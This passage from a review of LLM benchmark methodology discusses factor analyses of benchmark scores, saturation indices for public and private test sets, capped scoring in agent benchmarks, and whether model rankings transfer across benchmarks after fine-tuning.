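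Earlier studies had found that one dominant factor explained most benchmark scores, and one of them named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns suspected that this factor mainly reflected model size, because larger models do better on nearly everything. Kearns's basic statistical model also produced a dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the benchmarks shared and was moderately related to size. Kearns then allowed size to affect the hidden abilities and replaced the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped one. With these changes, the largest factor accounted for only 41% of the shared variance.

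Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size. But another version, which had the S-shaped relationship and no information about size, produced nearly the same factors, and the largest again accounted for 41%. So the change in shape, rather than the information about size, seems to have removed the dominant factor.

Kearns also tested how well the new model predicts scores on a part of the benchmark left out of the analysis. It was more accurate than an existing method for 12 of the 19 parts, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.47. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single part, a set of puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. Kearns makes no causal claim. A factor model can help show whether two benchmarks measure the same thing, but an experiment is still needed to show whether a fault has the same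 cause in both.

### Private and public test sets

Many researchers expect private test questions to keep a benchmark useful for longer in any domain. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares public and private benchmarks among 60 text benchmarks covering subjects such as coding, reasoning and factual knowledge. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the leading models' scores don't reliably distinguish them and are near the highest level any model has reached.

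Their index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, s₁ − s₅, with its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n}

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here n is the number of questions. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. Akhtar and colleagues treat 0.7 or more as high, and by this measure 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated.

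The standard formula for SE divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the analysis. This makes the errors look much larger. Suppose the best model scores 90% on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 87%. The index is about 0.87 with the square root, which counts as highly saturated, but about 0.01 with the standard formula, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the standard formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although their order changed little. The study is therefore more informative about how benchmarks rank by saturation than about how many are saturated.

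They found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and conclude that hiding the test data does not prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, chance alone would have produced that result about 6% of the time, so a simple count of saturated benchmarks could not have reached the usual 5% threshold. The comparison therefore can't rule out that private benchmarks take much longer to saturate.

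The study also looked at the benchmarks at one point in time, and measuring how long they last would require following them for years. Saturation is different from contamination, since a private test may keep answers out of the training data and still saturate because all the leading models have mastered the subject.

Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks released within the past two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant. The effect of the number of questions follows partly from the formula, since more questions reduce the SE and so lower the index for the same gap. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, but the kinds of benchmark differed too much in age to support a firm conclusion.

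Scoring can also make a benchmark look saturated. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) rescored published runs from eight agent benchmarks. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, the contest score separates the top ten systems, but they tie under a grade capped at the level of the median human. Nearly half of the runs beat that human, and the capped grade gives them no extra credit.

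### Whether rankings transfer better than scores

A fault can change every score on a benchmark and still leave the models in the right order. If model A is truly 5 points better than model B, a wrong answer key that lowers both scores by 10 points doesn't change their ranking. The order changes only if the fault lowers A's score by at least 5 points more than B's.

Moritz Hardt, in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because they often hold up on new data when scores don't. His evidence comes from image recognition. Popular models rank in largely the same order on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of tiny pictures in ten categories. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy pictures from the web that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make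 it. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

But those models had all trained on the same data, whereas language models differ in how much they have trained on questions like those in the test. Hardt also warns about benchmarks that combine many tasks into a single ranking. On some popular ones, adding a weak model can change the order of the strongest models.

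To correct for unequal practice, he proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before the test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), from Hardt's group, reports that rankings transferred poorly between benchmarks when the researchers tested models as released, and well after this extra training. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found something similar without a training set, using reinforcement learning to familiarize the models with the task at test time. GSM8K and MathQA ranked the models quite differently before this step and much more similarly after it. Both benchmarks test mathematics, so the result can't show that rankings transfer between subjects.

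In the fine-tuning study, a single number for each model and another for each benchmark explained almost all the scores that remained after training:

score of model i on benchmark j ≈ aᵢ × bⱼ.

If every b is positive, every benchmark ranks the models by their a values. Rankings then transfer perfectly, but the benchmarks have no discriminant validity, because a mathematics test and a geography test would rank the models identically. Kearns found several factors instead of one. The results may be compatible, because Kearns's models had no extra training and some of the factors could reflect how familiar the models were with each kind of puzzle.

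The ranking after fine-tuning also reflects how well models could perform with further training. Someone who plans to use a model as released wants to know how well it performs now, including any advantage from relevant earlier training. Outsiders often can't fine-tune closed models in the same way as open ones, so they can't use this method on every model they want to compare.

Rankings are least reliable where models' scores are close. Hu reports that the scores of neighbouring systems in the SWE-bench Verified top ten differ by less than the errors in the benchmark's tests. Correcting those errors reordered neighbours no more than deleting a random sixth of each system's passes did, so their original order carried little information.

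Format faults can disturb rankings more than wrong answer keys do, because they affect some models and not others. In February 2025, Hugging Face corrected how its Open LLM Leaderboard read answers to a set of hard mathematics problems and rescored 3,751 submissions. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the average on those problems rose by 4.66 points and that some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. A small change in score can move a model past many others on such a long leaderboard, but the order changed only because the old software had marked some models down more than others.
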